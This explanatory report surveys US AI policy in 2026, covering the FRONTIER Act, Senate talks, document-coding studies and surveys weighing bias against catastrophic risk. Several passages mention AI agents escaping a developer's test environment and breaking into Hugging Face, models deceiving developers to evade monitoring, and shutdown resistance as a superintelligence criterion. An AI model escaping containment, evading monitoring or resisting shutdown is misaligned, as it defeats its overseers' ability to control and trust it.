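| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuous review by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The bill fixes several weaknesses of New York City's bias audits, though the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must give the auditor access to its records, staff and systems, and can't make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.

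The licensed verifier has a harder job because it must judge whether the safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the company followed it. The model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. This is a cost-benefit test like the one Shulman and Thornley use, but the bill doesn't say how to value the benefits. A developer that expects its model to cure several cancers could use that forecast to justify a considerable risk.

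Fathom (2026), a non-profit that says it developed this system of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill. It also asked for stronger powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and anyone who deliberately broke it could face ten years in prison. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of such a risk. According to Transformer, the decision to block Anthropic's models in June came out of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump. Under the bill, a final order would have required written reasons, and the company could have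 challenged it in court.

Penalties for ordinary violations could reach $1 million a day. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports. An injured person could sue a verifier only over deliberate misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would gain no new right to sue the developer.

The bill would block states from putting new duties on developers to disclose, audit or report catastrophic risks. Citing Trahan's office, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that federal rules would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the bill expressly lets states use civil rights and privacy law against organisations that deploy AI. Trump's December 2025 order took nearly the opposite approach, singling out Colorado's discrimination law. If both policies took full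 effect, states would lose much of their power over both catastrophic risk and everyday algorithmic harm, and federal rules would replace state rules only for catastrophic risk.

### The events that moved Congress

Two events in the summer of 2026 made the subject politically urgent. The first was the Hugging Face breach. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that week as a reason to support the bill. But the sponsors had written most of the bill before the breach, and the discussion draft already contained the safety plans, outside audits and fines seven weeks earlier.

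The second was the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to LaCasse's sources, his resignation was a large part of why the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune began negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed letting the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

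Within three weeks of the first reports, the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was no agreement yet and that the committee couldn't act before the November election. A dramatic warning had brought senators from both parties together, but they hadn't settled how much power the government should have over developers. Trump said existing powers were enough and asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

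Other members of Congress wanted much more than audits. In September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut it down. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had arguably already met the second criterion. The bill is much closer than the FRONTIER Act to what the most worried AI risk experts have asked for since the 2023 pause letter, but it has much less Republican support.

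The midterm elections improved the prospects for legislation, though perhaps not for a bipartisan bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has won a House seat.

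Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Even if every Democrat voted to override him, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any law passed before 2029 will therefore probably have to be acceptable to either Trump or many Republicans, which makes something like the original FRONTIER Act more likely than a ban on superintelligence.

### The experts' agenda or a national-security version?

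The Trump administration has adopted a national-security version of the experts' agenda. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that, under the order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which models the government's voluntary scheme covers. The White House finished the scheme's rules in August but hadn't published them by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Trump then put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that this approach treats model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy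 and civil rights.

Secrecy is a problem for AI risk experts too. They share the security agencies' fear of bioweapons and cyberattacks, and instructions for either should clearly stay secret. But they also worry about models that their own developers can't control, and they want outsiders to be able to check a developer's claims about control. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to release its testing rules.

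Legislators have taken more from the experts. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Large developers would also have to assess models they use only internally. These provisions come from years of research on how advanced AI might escape human control. An official worried only about foreign hackers would have little reason to write them. However, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act mentions human extinction.

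Britain's experience suggests that an institute can adopt a security label without abandoning the concerns of AI risk experts. Five months after the British institute changed its name and stopped working on bias and other everyday algorithmic harm, it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, the subject that matters most to those experts.

Some organisations that work on everyday harm have joined the campaign on catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed a letter to Senate leaders alongside the Future of Life Institute and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which warned of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". It asked for binding federal standards and for states to remain free to go further.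 The letter did not mention discrimination, although Consumer Reports had supported Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination.

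## What government documents and hearings give space to

One letter that leaves out discrimination is weak evidence of what officials care about. Researchers have better evidence from counting what officials write and say about AI in hundreds of documents and more than a million speeches. If bias were officials' main concern, it should rank near the top of these counts, but it ranks first in only one, a study of state committee reports.

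### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents that deal directly with AI. They include bills, statutes, executive orders and agency documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains.

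For a larger project at MIT, a language model had already scored each document on 24 risks. A document gets the lowest score if it doesn't mention the risk. It gets the middle score if it gives the risk a few sentences at most, with no specific measures, such as a bill that only lists bias among the dangers of AI. The top score, "good coverage", requires clear measures or procedures, such as instructions to agencies on how to test for bias, usually in a paragraph or more.

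Hung and colleagues use these scores to measure breadth, the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk, and depth, the share of the documents mentioning it that cover it well. For example, 332 documents mention the security of AI systems (a breadth of 49%), and 73 of those cover it well (a depth of 22%).

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
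| Weak security of AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 32 | 38% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
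| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 | 19% |

Federal documents mention system security almost four times as often as unfair discrimination. They also mention dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop weapons or deceiving people, more often than discrimination. Some documents deal with bias under the heading of unequal performance, but at most 171 documents mention either discrimination or unequal performance, about half the number that mention security.

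Discrimination scores much higher on depth. When federal authors mention it, they are more likely to say what somebody should do about it than they are for most other risks. As a result, almost as many documents cover discrimination in detail (37) as dangerous capabilities (40), and a difference of three documents is too small to be meaningful. But depth can mislead when few documents mention a risk. Toxic content has the highest depth, at 45%, although only 17 documents cover it in detail.

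The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals. Only 38 documents mention it, and ten cover it well. Some texts on loss of control may fall under dangerous capabilities instead, because that category includes an AI system's ability to copy itself. Another category that matters to AI risk experts covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Its count is 112 documents according to the study's labels, but the appendix swaps its definition with the one for fraud, so the true count could be 160. Either number is higher than the one for discrimination.

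The two largest categories, weak security and lack of robustness, don't belong clearly to either agenda. Weak security means an attacker could break into or manipulate an AI system. Lack of robustness means the system doesn't work reliably, which could lead to a wrongful benefit denial or a weapon that hits the wrong target. Any large organisation worries about these problems when it buys software, and much of the federal archive concerns the government's own use of AI. National security comes up in 415 of the documents and public administration in 392. Finance, which a panel of experts rated among the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, comes up in 93, although lending is one of the main areas where a biased score can hurt people.

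Competitive dynamics is the most doubtful of the large categories. It is supposed to cover the danger that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems. A bill that only urges America to stay ahead of China shouldn't count, because it treats the race as something to win. A human reader could usually tell the difference, but a language model working through hundreds of documents may often have missed it. Only 41 of the 251 documents offer detailed measures.

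### What the federal count leaves out

AGORA generally excludes laws that apply to AI without being about it. It therefore omits Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which include the laws behind the iTutorGroup and Workday cases. As a result, the count understates how much civil rights protection people have. It may also understate officials' concern, since a legislator who thinks existing statutes cover software has less reason to write a new bill.

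The archive also leaves out general laws against hacking and biological weapons, but those laws mostly apply to the attacker and don't require a developer to test a model before releasing it. Title VII, by contrast, already applies to an employer that uses a biased tool. So leaving out general laws probably distorts the archive's picture of discrimination more than its picture of catastrophic risk.

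Every document also counts equally, so a major executive order has the same weight as a section of a flood-forecasting law that sets up a research fellowship and names machine learning as a possible research priority.

The language model that scored the documents is another source of error. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the project compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the scores, which are meant to show broad patterns, tend to show coverage that isn't there when a document uses the language of governance. "Governance failure" would have ranked second in the table, with 267 documents, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative considers the model's interpretation of that category too poor to use. The gap between 332 documents on security and 87 on discrimination is probably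 too large for these errors to explain, but they could easily explain the smaller gap between 87 and 123.

The study also pools six years and three administrations, so it can't show whether federal attention moved from bias towards frontier models. It stops before the executive order of June 2026 and the FRONTIER Act, so a count that ran to the end of 2026 would probably include more on dangerous capabilities.

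### State committees put bias first

When Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues did the research for *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and 18 of those committees had published reports. The researchers read all 18 reports and matched each risk to the same MIT list of 24 risks, counting any explicit mention, however short.

Unfair discrimination came up most often, in 11 of the 18 reports. Nine mentioned unequal performance across groups, and eight mentioned inequality and worse jobs. Only three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and two mentioned dangerous capabilities. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, a risk that appears in 48% of the research papers used for comparison.

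This is nearly the reverse of the federal ranking. System security, which ranked first in the federal documents, appeared in three state reports, and competitive dynamics appeared in one. The most likely reason is that the two levels of government do different work. States run schools, benefit programmes and much of policing, where a biased system would harm their own residents, and they have no foreign rivals to arm against. The methods also differed, with people reading the state reports and a model scoring the federal documents, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order.

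The reports are also fairly old, with most dating from 2023 to 2025 and Vermont's from 2020. California's entry is a 2023 report on generative AI, not the 2025 report on frontier policy that preceded SB 53. California and Illinois both passed frontier safety laws after their committees had reported, so a committee report that left out catastrophic risk was a poor predictor of what the legislature would do later.

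Even on bias, the committees were less worried than this ranking suggests. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how fully each report discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in nine areas, giving zero for no discussion, one for a passing mention and two for a substantive discussion. With 18 states, an area could get at most 36 points for each. Government services got 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No state mentioned any risk in agriculture. Eleven committees gave economic growth as one of their reasons for studying AI.

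The mix of participants may explain some of this. New Jersey's committee called for attention to underserved communities, but of the 35 outsiders who informed its work, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. The study didn't include interviews with committee members, so it doesn't show what they privately thought.

### What senators and witnesses took for granted

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses and found three beliefs that company representatives voiced and senators took up:

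- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead it, so that it reflects American values and not China's.

Leach argues that these beliefs drew attention away from present harms, including discrimination and environmental damage. If AI is going to cure cancer, a biased hiring tool seems like a small harm in comparison. Senators sometimes left out the companies' caveats. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them that AI systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

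But the warnings of AI risk experts had little further effect. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed the 2023 pause letter, testified. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach reads this as a belief in technological inevitability. Blumenthal could also have been making a realistic forecast of how his colleagues would vote.

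The analysis is qualitative, and one person did the coding. Leach looked for shared assumptions and quotes good examples of them, but doesn't measure how much time the hearings spent on bias, jobs or catastrophe. The paper is also inconsistent about how many people spoke. It counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants in one place and gives 21 witnesses in another, so industry supplied either nearly two-thirds of the witnesses or just under half. Two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms, though not the kind that civil rights enforcers handle.

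### China in Congress, jobs in parliaments

Rivalry with China also dominates what members of Congress say outside hearings, according to *What Washington Says About AGI*, an online survey from January 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One language model searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another scored those statements for how seriously the member took AGI, existential risk and competition with China.

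About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. Of the 21 the survey names, seven worried only or mainly about losing a race to China, rather than about AGI itself. For 151 members, the search found no substantial statement about AI.

These numbers are rough. One person produced them for a few hundred dollars, checked many of the quotations but only some of the scores, and describes the scores as noisy. A member with no quotation online may still have a view. A commenter who works in policy wrote that politicians can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The survey came out before the Hugging Face breach and the Senate talks, so the number who take AGI seriously is probably higher now.

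The best count that extends beyond the United States covers speeches about AI and work. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. Of these, 5,317 connected AI with work, or about one in 285. The share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% by early 2026.

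When speakers described AI as a threat to work, 53.1% of the threat content was about losing jobs and income. Control of workers by software accounted for 19.5%, falling behind in the AI economy for 14.8% and skills gaps for 12.5%. Chueri and Törnberg used a program to group summaries of the speeches, then labelled the groups by hand, and they treat the results as exploratory. The shares cover only speeches about AI and work, so they don't show that parliaments worry about jobs more than about discrimination or catastrophe.

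More than half of the responses that speakers proposed (55.2%) were investment and support for adopting AI. Regulation made up 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%. Within regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the creative industries, and the smallest was limits on automated management, at 13%. Parties in government were more inclined than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity, perhaps as much because they are responsible for the economy as because they believe it.

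How much attention job loss gets depends on the source. It is the threat mentioned most often in parliamentary speeches about work, and eight of 18 state committees raised inequality and worse jobs, but only 36 of the 684 federal documents did. A politician can warn about unemployment in a speech without knowing what legislation to propose.

### From attention to action

A bill can get the top score for coverage even if it never becomes law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted by legal status all the documents in the AGORA archive, most of which are American. Of the texts written as binding law, 43% were enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were still proposals. These figures aren't broken down by risk, so they don't show whether bills on discrimination fail more often than bills on security.

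Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills in Congress, showed one enacted law as of 3 August 2026. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. It addresses an everyday harm other than discrimination. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would let people sue over biased algorithms, had only been introduced, as had a bill to stop some Medicare plans from denying care based on an AI output alone. The FRONTIER Act hasn't passed either. The tracker is selective and would miss small AI provisions inside larger laws, such as the flood-forecasting fellowship.

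Even instruments already in force may contain few enforceable provisions. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 21 prominent instruments, from the EU's AI Act to companies' own safety policies, on eight broad areas of risk. Of the pairings of instrument and risk area, 58% had no coverage and 30% had only a mention. Just 2% had both specific provisions and a way to enforce them, almost all in European Union law. On keeping AI under control, Anthropic's voluntary policy scored higher than the AI Act. One person did this scoring too, and because it covers company policies as well as legislation, it is weak evidence about officials in particular.

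A detailed law also does not guarantee action. Colorado's 2024 act had some of the most detailed provisions on algorithmic discrimination in the country but never took effect, and New York City barely enforced its audit law.

The count can also miss government actions that affect AI. President Trump's April 2025 order on disparate impact concerned civil rights enforcement in general, so an archive of AI documents would normally leave it out. But it probably changed how federal agencies treat biased software more than most of the 87 documents that mention discrimination did.

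## What officials and experts say in surveys

In surveys, officials and experts don't divide neatly into officials who fear bias and experts who fear catastrophe. American local politicians surveyed in 2022 and 2023 were far more confident that AI would increase surveillance than that it would change the amount of discrimination. Most national security professionals surveyed in 2026 put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept. When thousands of AI researchers were asked for their greatest worry, they named bias slightly more often than existential risk.

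### Local politicians before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials, rather than staff, in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second surveyed a separate sample of 504 in spring 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. Of the respondents, 57% were Republicans.

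Most questions were about what AI would do between 2025 and 2050, either in the official's own community or more widely. Across both years, 83% of officials expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 64% worse data security. Nearly half (48%) expected fewer local jobs.

The officials were much less sure about bias and discrimination. 21% answered "don't know" and 28% chose the neutral option, so only about half expected AI to make discrimination in their community either worse or better. The other half may still have thought discrimination important, because the question was about change. An official who believed that local employers already discriminated, and that software would do so at the same rate, should have chosen the neutral option.

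About half of officials (52%) supported bias audits of hiring systems, far fewer than supported stricter data privacy rules (80%) or retraining for people who lose their jobs to automation (76%). Each official saw only five of the fifteen policy questions, so roughly 340 people answered the one on bias audits, and true support could be a little under half.

Party made almost no difference to how officials expected AI to affect bias, but it clearly affected whether they wanted audits. In 2022, Republicans rated audits about three-quarters of a point lower than comparable Democrats on a five-point scale. Since their forecasts were so similar, these officials probably disagreed about what government should do. This suggests that party politics explains policy on discrimination better than beliefs about AI do.

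The survey is much less useful on catastrophic risk. None of the 17 questions about AI's effects concerned engineered pandemics or loss of control. The closest was about war between great powers, which 56% thought AI would make more likely. On policy, 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". But this wording combines the two agendas, so people who cared only about safety or only about fairness could have agreed.

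ChatGPT's release seems to have changed officials' support for regulation more than their views about which harms to expect. The share of officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Their expectations about particular effects, including bias, showed no statistically significant change.

Just over half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI (the paper gives both 52% and 54%), and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what they would do in office. They are most useful as a baseline of opinion before President Biden's executive order, Colorado's 2024 act and all of the frontier safety laws.

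### State legislators

A smaller survey reached politicians with more power over AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. About 2% responded, or 129 offices in 44 states. Because the responses came from offices, aides may have written some of them.

Given a choice of two statements, 73% of the legislators chose the one that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern and that innovators needed to take them more seriously. The alternative was that AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and that its social and ethical risks would not be too hard to address. The parties differed little, with 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans choosing the first statement. Of all the legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, and 45% would have supported a law requiring companies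 to assess the risks of certain AI products.

This looks like broad concern about everyday algorithmic harm, but "social and ethical risks" is a vague phrase. Jacobson and colleagues also studied four sets of state debates and found that the parties often stopped agreeing once a debate turned to race. In 2019, for example, Idaho considered a bill on algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the tools could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the supporters argued for transparency instead, and legislators removed the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias. The bill then passed unanimously. In 2021, a Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

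So the survey probably overstates how much legislators agreed about discrimination, and it may also overstate how much they cared about AI. The offices that responded resembled state legislatures as a whole in gender, chamber and years of service, though they were somewhat more Republican. But only about 2% of offices answered the questionnaire, and those were probably unusually interested in AI.

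### National security professionals in 2026

The most recent figures are in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which announced the results of a 70-question survey of current and former national security decision-makers, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Of those surveyed, 72% put an adversary's misuse of AI, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons, among their top three threats.

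Thirty-three percent of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. Forty percent saw at least a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe, which the survey defined as an event that kills at least 10 million people.

They also considered how much risk of catastrophe they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI, and 61% thought the actual risk was already at or above that limit. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have thought the risk was below 5% but still at or above their limit.

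Respondents didn't always prioritize the harms they thought AI could cause. Although 87% thought AI could work out sensitive information from public or commercially available data, only 6% put this among their top three threats.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey and has campaigned for years on the dangers these respondents described. That doesn't make the answers wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in eliciting probabilities, was a partner in the work. But the announcement doesn't give the total number of respondents or the response rate. The specialist sections had few respondents, with 42 people completing the one on cybersecurity and 25 answering questions on chemical and biological weapons.

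The survey's subject matters more than its funder. It covered the military, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, so it was unlikely to find that respondents worried mainly about biased hiring tools. It does show that catastrophic risk is a mainstream concern among at least some people who have held senior government posts. The survey closed before the summer's loss-of-control incidents, and concern may have grown since. The report's lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, was sure that the incidents would have influenced the answers.

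### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

The best recent evidence on experts comes from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets people learn from one another without meeting. It works like this:

1. Each expert answers the questions anonymously and can give reasons.
2. The organisers show everyone how the answers were distributed, along with the anonymous reasons.
3. The experts answer again, changing their minds if they wish, and the organisers can repeat the process.

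Anonymity makes it harder for a famous panellist to sway the rest. Repeated rounds help clear up disagreements that arise only because panellists read a question differently. Experts who still disagree at the end probably have a real difference of opinion.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts judged the same 24 risks that researchers had used to score federal documents and state committee reports.

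For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. If an expert gave 20 points to level 3, 60 to level 4 and 20 to level 5, the risk would have a mean severity of 4 and a 20% chance of catastrophe.

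These five risks had the highest mean severity if governments and companies took no further precautions:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

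Unfair discrimination isn't in this table, and it wasn't among the five risks panellists chose most often when they picked the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 27% of the panel picked them.

But the panel still took discrimination seriously. Even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. On the survey's scale, catastrophic harm includes worldwide systemic oppression and very large financial losses, which helps explain these estimates. One panellist thought it would be hard, even with precautions, to keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another gave 70 points to "substantial" harm, 30 to "severe" harm and none to catastrophe.

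The panel behind the ranking included people who study discrimination as well as people who study catastrophe. A hundred panellists listed discrimination among their areas of expertise, compared with 120 for dangerous capabilities and 84 for weapons and cyberattacks. But panellists rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so partly different groups scored discrimination and weapons. If weapons specialists exaggerate the dangers of their field more than discrimination specialists do, the ranking will be skewed towards weapons. The question about top concerns avoids this problem, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks.

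The probabilities deserve more doubt than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than skilled forecasters do, and that people alarmed about AI may be more willing to take part. They invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of those completed the survey. The other respondents came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design but had no say over the results.

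The panel included policymakers from national governments and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary. However, only 12 panellists gave government as their employer, and the paper combines their answers with everyone else's. Separate figures wouldn't mean much, since each of the 12 rated only some of the risks.

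### What thousands of AI researchers worry about

Most people who work on AI don't specialise in its risks. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed this wider group in June and July 2024. They emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. About 7.6% replied, leaving 4,260 usable responses.

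Researchers answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the survey team sorted the 3,718 replies into categories by hand. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Bias made up 4.5% of replies and existential risk 3.4%.

O'Donovan and colleagues see the last figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. It is good evidence that most AI researchers aren't AI risk experts, but the exact figure depends on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of replies, and adding existential risk brings the total to at most 7.4%. Bias and inequality together come to at most 8.3%. These totals are upper limits because a reply could belong to more than one category. "Malicious use" could cover anything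 from a scam to a biological weapon. The safest reading is that everyday discrimination and loss of control were each the main worry of only a small minority.

Asking people for their greatest worry also leaves out their other concerns. Few of the researchers named bias as their greatest worry, but almost all agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Only 9% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

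Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%), but 81% of the respondents were men. With equal numbers of men and women, about 6% of respondents would have named bias.

The survey also provides a modest test of whether beliefs about the future explain priorities. About half of the researchers (51%) thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. The difference is in the expected direction, but those who thought it was inevitable were also more likely to worry about privacy, which has little to do with superintelligence. People may rarely make loss of control their main worry unless they believe very powerful AI is coming, but that belief is far from enough, since 95% of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable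 named something else.

### Why the surveys are hard to compare

The local politicians' 52% support for bias audits and the Delphi panel's 21% chance of catastrophe come from different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that the two groups have different priorities. Most of the other survey figures also come from different questions.

| Survey | Who answered | When | What they judged | Period |
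| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobson and colleagues | 129 state legislative offices | 2021–22 | Which of two statements they preferred | None given |
| Hatz and colleagues | 1,028 local politicians | 2022 and 2023 | Whether AI would increase or reduce something | 2025–2050 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | 2024 | Their greatest worry | None given |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk and governance specialists | 2025 | How severe each harm would be | To 2030 |
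| Institute for Security and Technology | National security professionals | 2026 | Leading threats and the chance of catastrophe | Mostly to 2050 |

Suppose a benefits official thinks that faulty software treats thousands of claimants unfairly each year and will continue to do so at the same rate. She also sees a 6% chance that AI will kill 10 million people by 2050. In the local officials' survey, she would say that AI will have no effect on the level of bias. In the national security survey, she would be one of the 40% who see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. If asked for her greatest worry, she might well write "bias", because she deals with it every day. With the same views throughout, she would look indifferent to discrimination, alarmed about catastrophe or mainly concerned with discrimination, depending on the survey.

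The answers are also hard to compare because the two surveys of politicians ended in 2023 and the Delphi study took place in late 2025. AI became much more capable in between, so differences in the answers could reflect when people were asked as much as what jobs they have. The definition of "catastrophe" also varies, from a million deaths or $100 billion in losses in one survey to 10 million deaths in another.

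Nearly all of these surveys had low response rates, which could skew the results in either direction. People who fear AI may be more eager to answer, and so may people who are excited about it. Comparisons within one survey are safer because respondents were at least answering similar questions. It is reasonable to say, for example, that local politicians were more certain about surveillance than about bias, or that the Delphi panel rated weapons above discrimination.

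None of these surveys asks officials and AI risk experts the same questions and compares their answers. The survey of state legislators comes closest, because it reused many questions from an earlier study of public and expert opinion by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. But Jacobson and colleagues used it to study how Democrats and Republicans differed, and the "experts" in such studies usually include people who don't work on catastrophic risk.

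The shared list of 24 risks also allows a rough comparison of what experts say with what governments write. Federal documents, like the Delphi panel, put dangerous capabilities ahead of discrimination, while the state committee reports did the reverse. This difference may not reflect disagreement about the risks, because committee members could accept all of the panel's probabilities and still write about the systems their own states run.

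Surveys could test that possibility, but they have mostly missed the people best placed to answer. The local officials were elected, many of the national security professionals have left government, and the Delphi panel had 12 government employees. Migineishvili and colleagues note that little is known about what policymakers consider when they legislate on AI. Interviews with staff provide some of this information, but from far fewer people. A more useful survey would ask legislative aides, agency lawyers and AI risk experts to divide 100 hours of work among the same list of harms, once as they personally thought best and once as their job required. If the aides' two answers differed widely and their personal answer resembled the experts', the job would explain the difference in priorities. If the aides' personal answers also differed from the experts', beliefs would matter more.

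## How legislative and agency staff choose what to work on

In May and June 2023, an advocate from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff about the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the staff seemed open to the idea that AI could cause human extinction, but hardly any planned to work on it. A survey of their beliefs alone would not have shown this.

The advocate, who writes as Orpheus, described the meetings in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, an online dialogue with hath. There are similar accounts from Westminster, and two academics have interviewed civil servants. These sources suggest that staff choose their work largely by what their job lets them finish.

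### Worried staff without a plan

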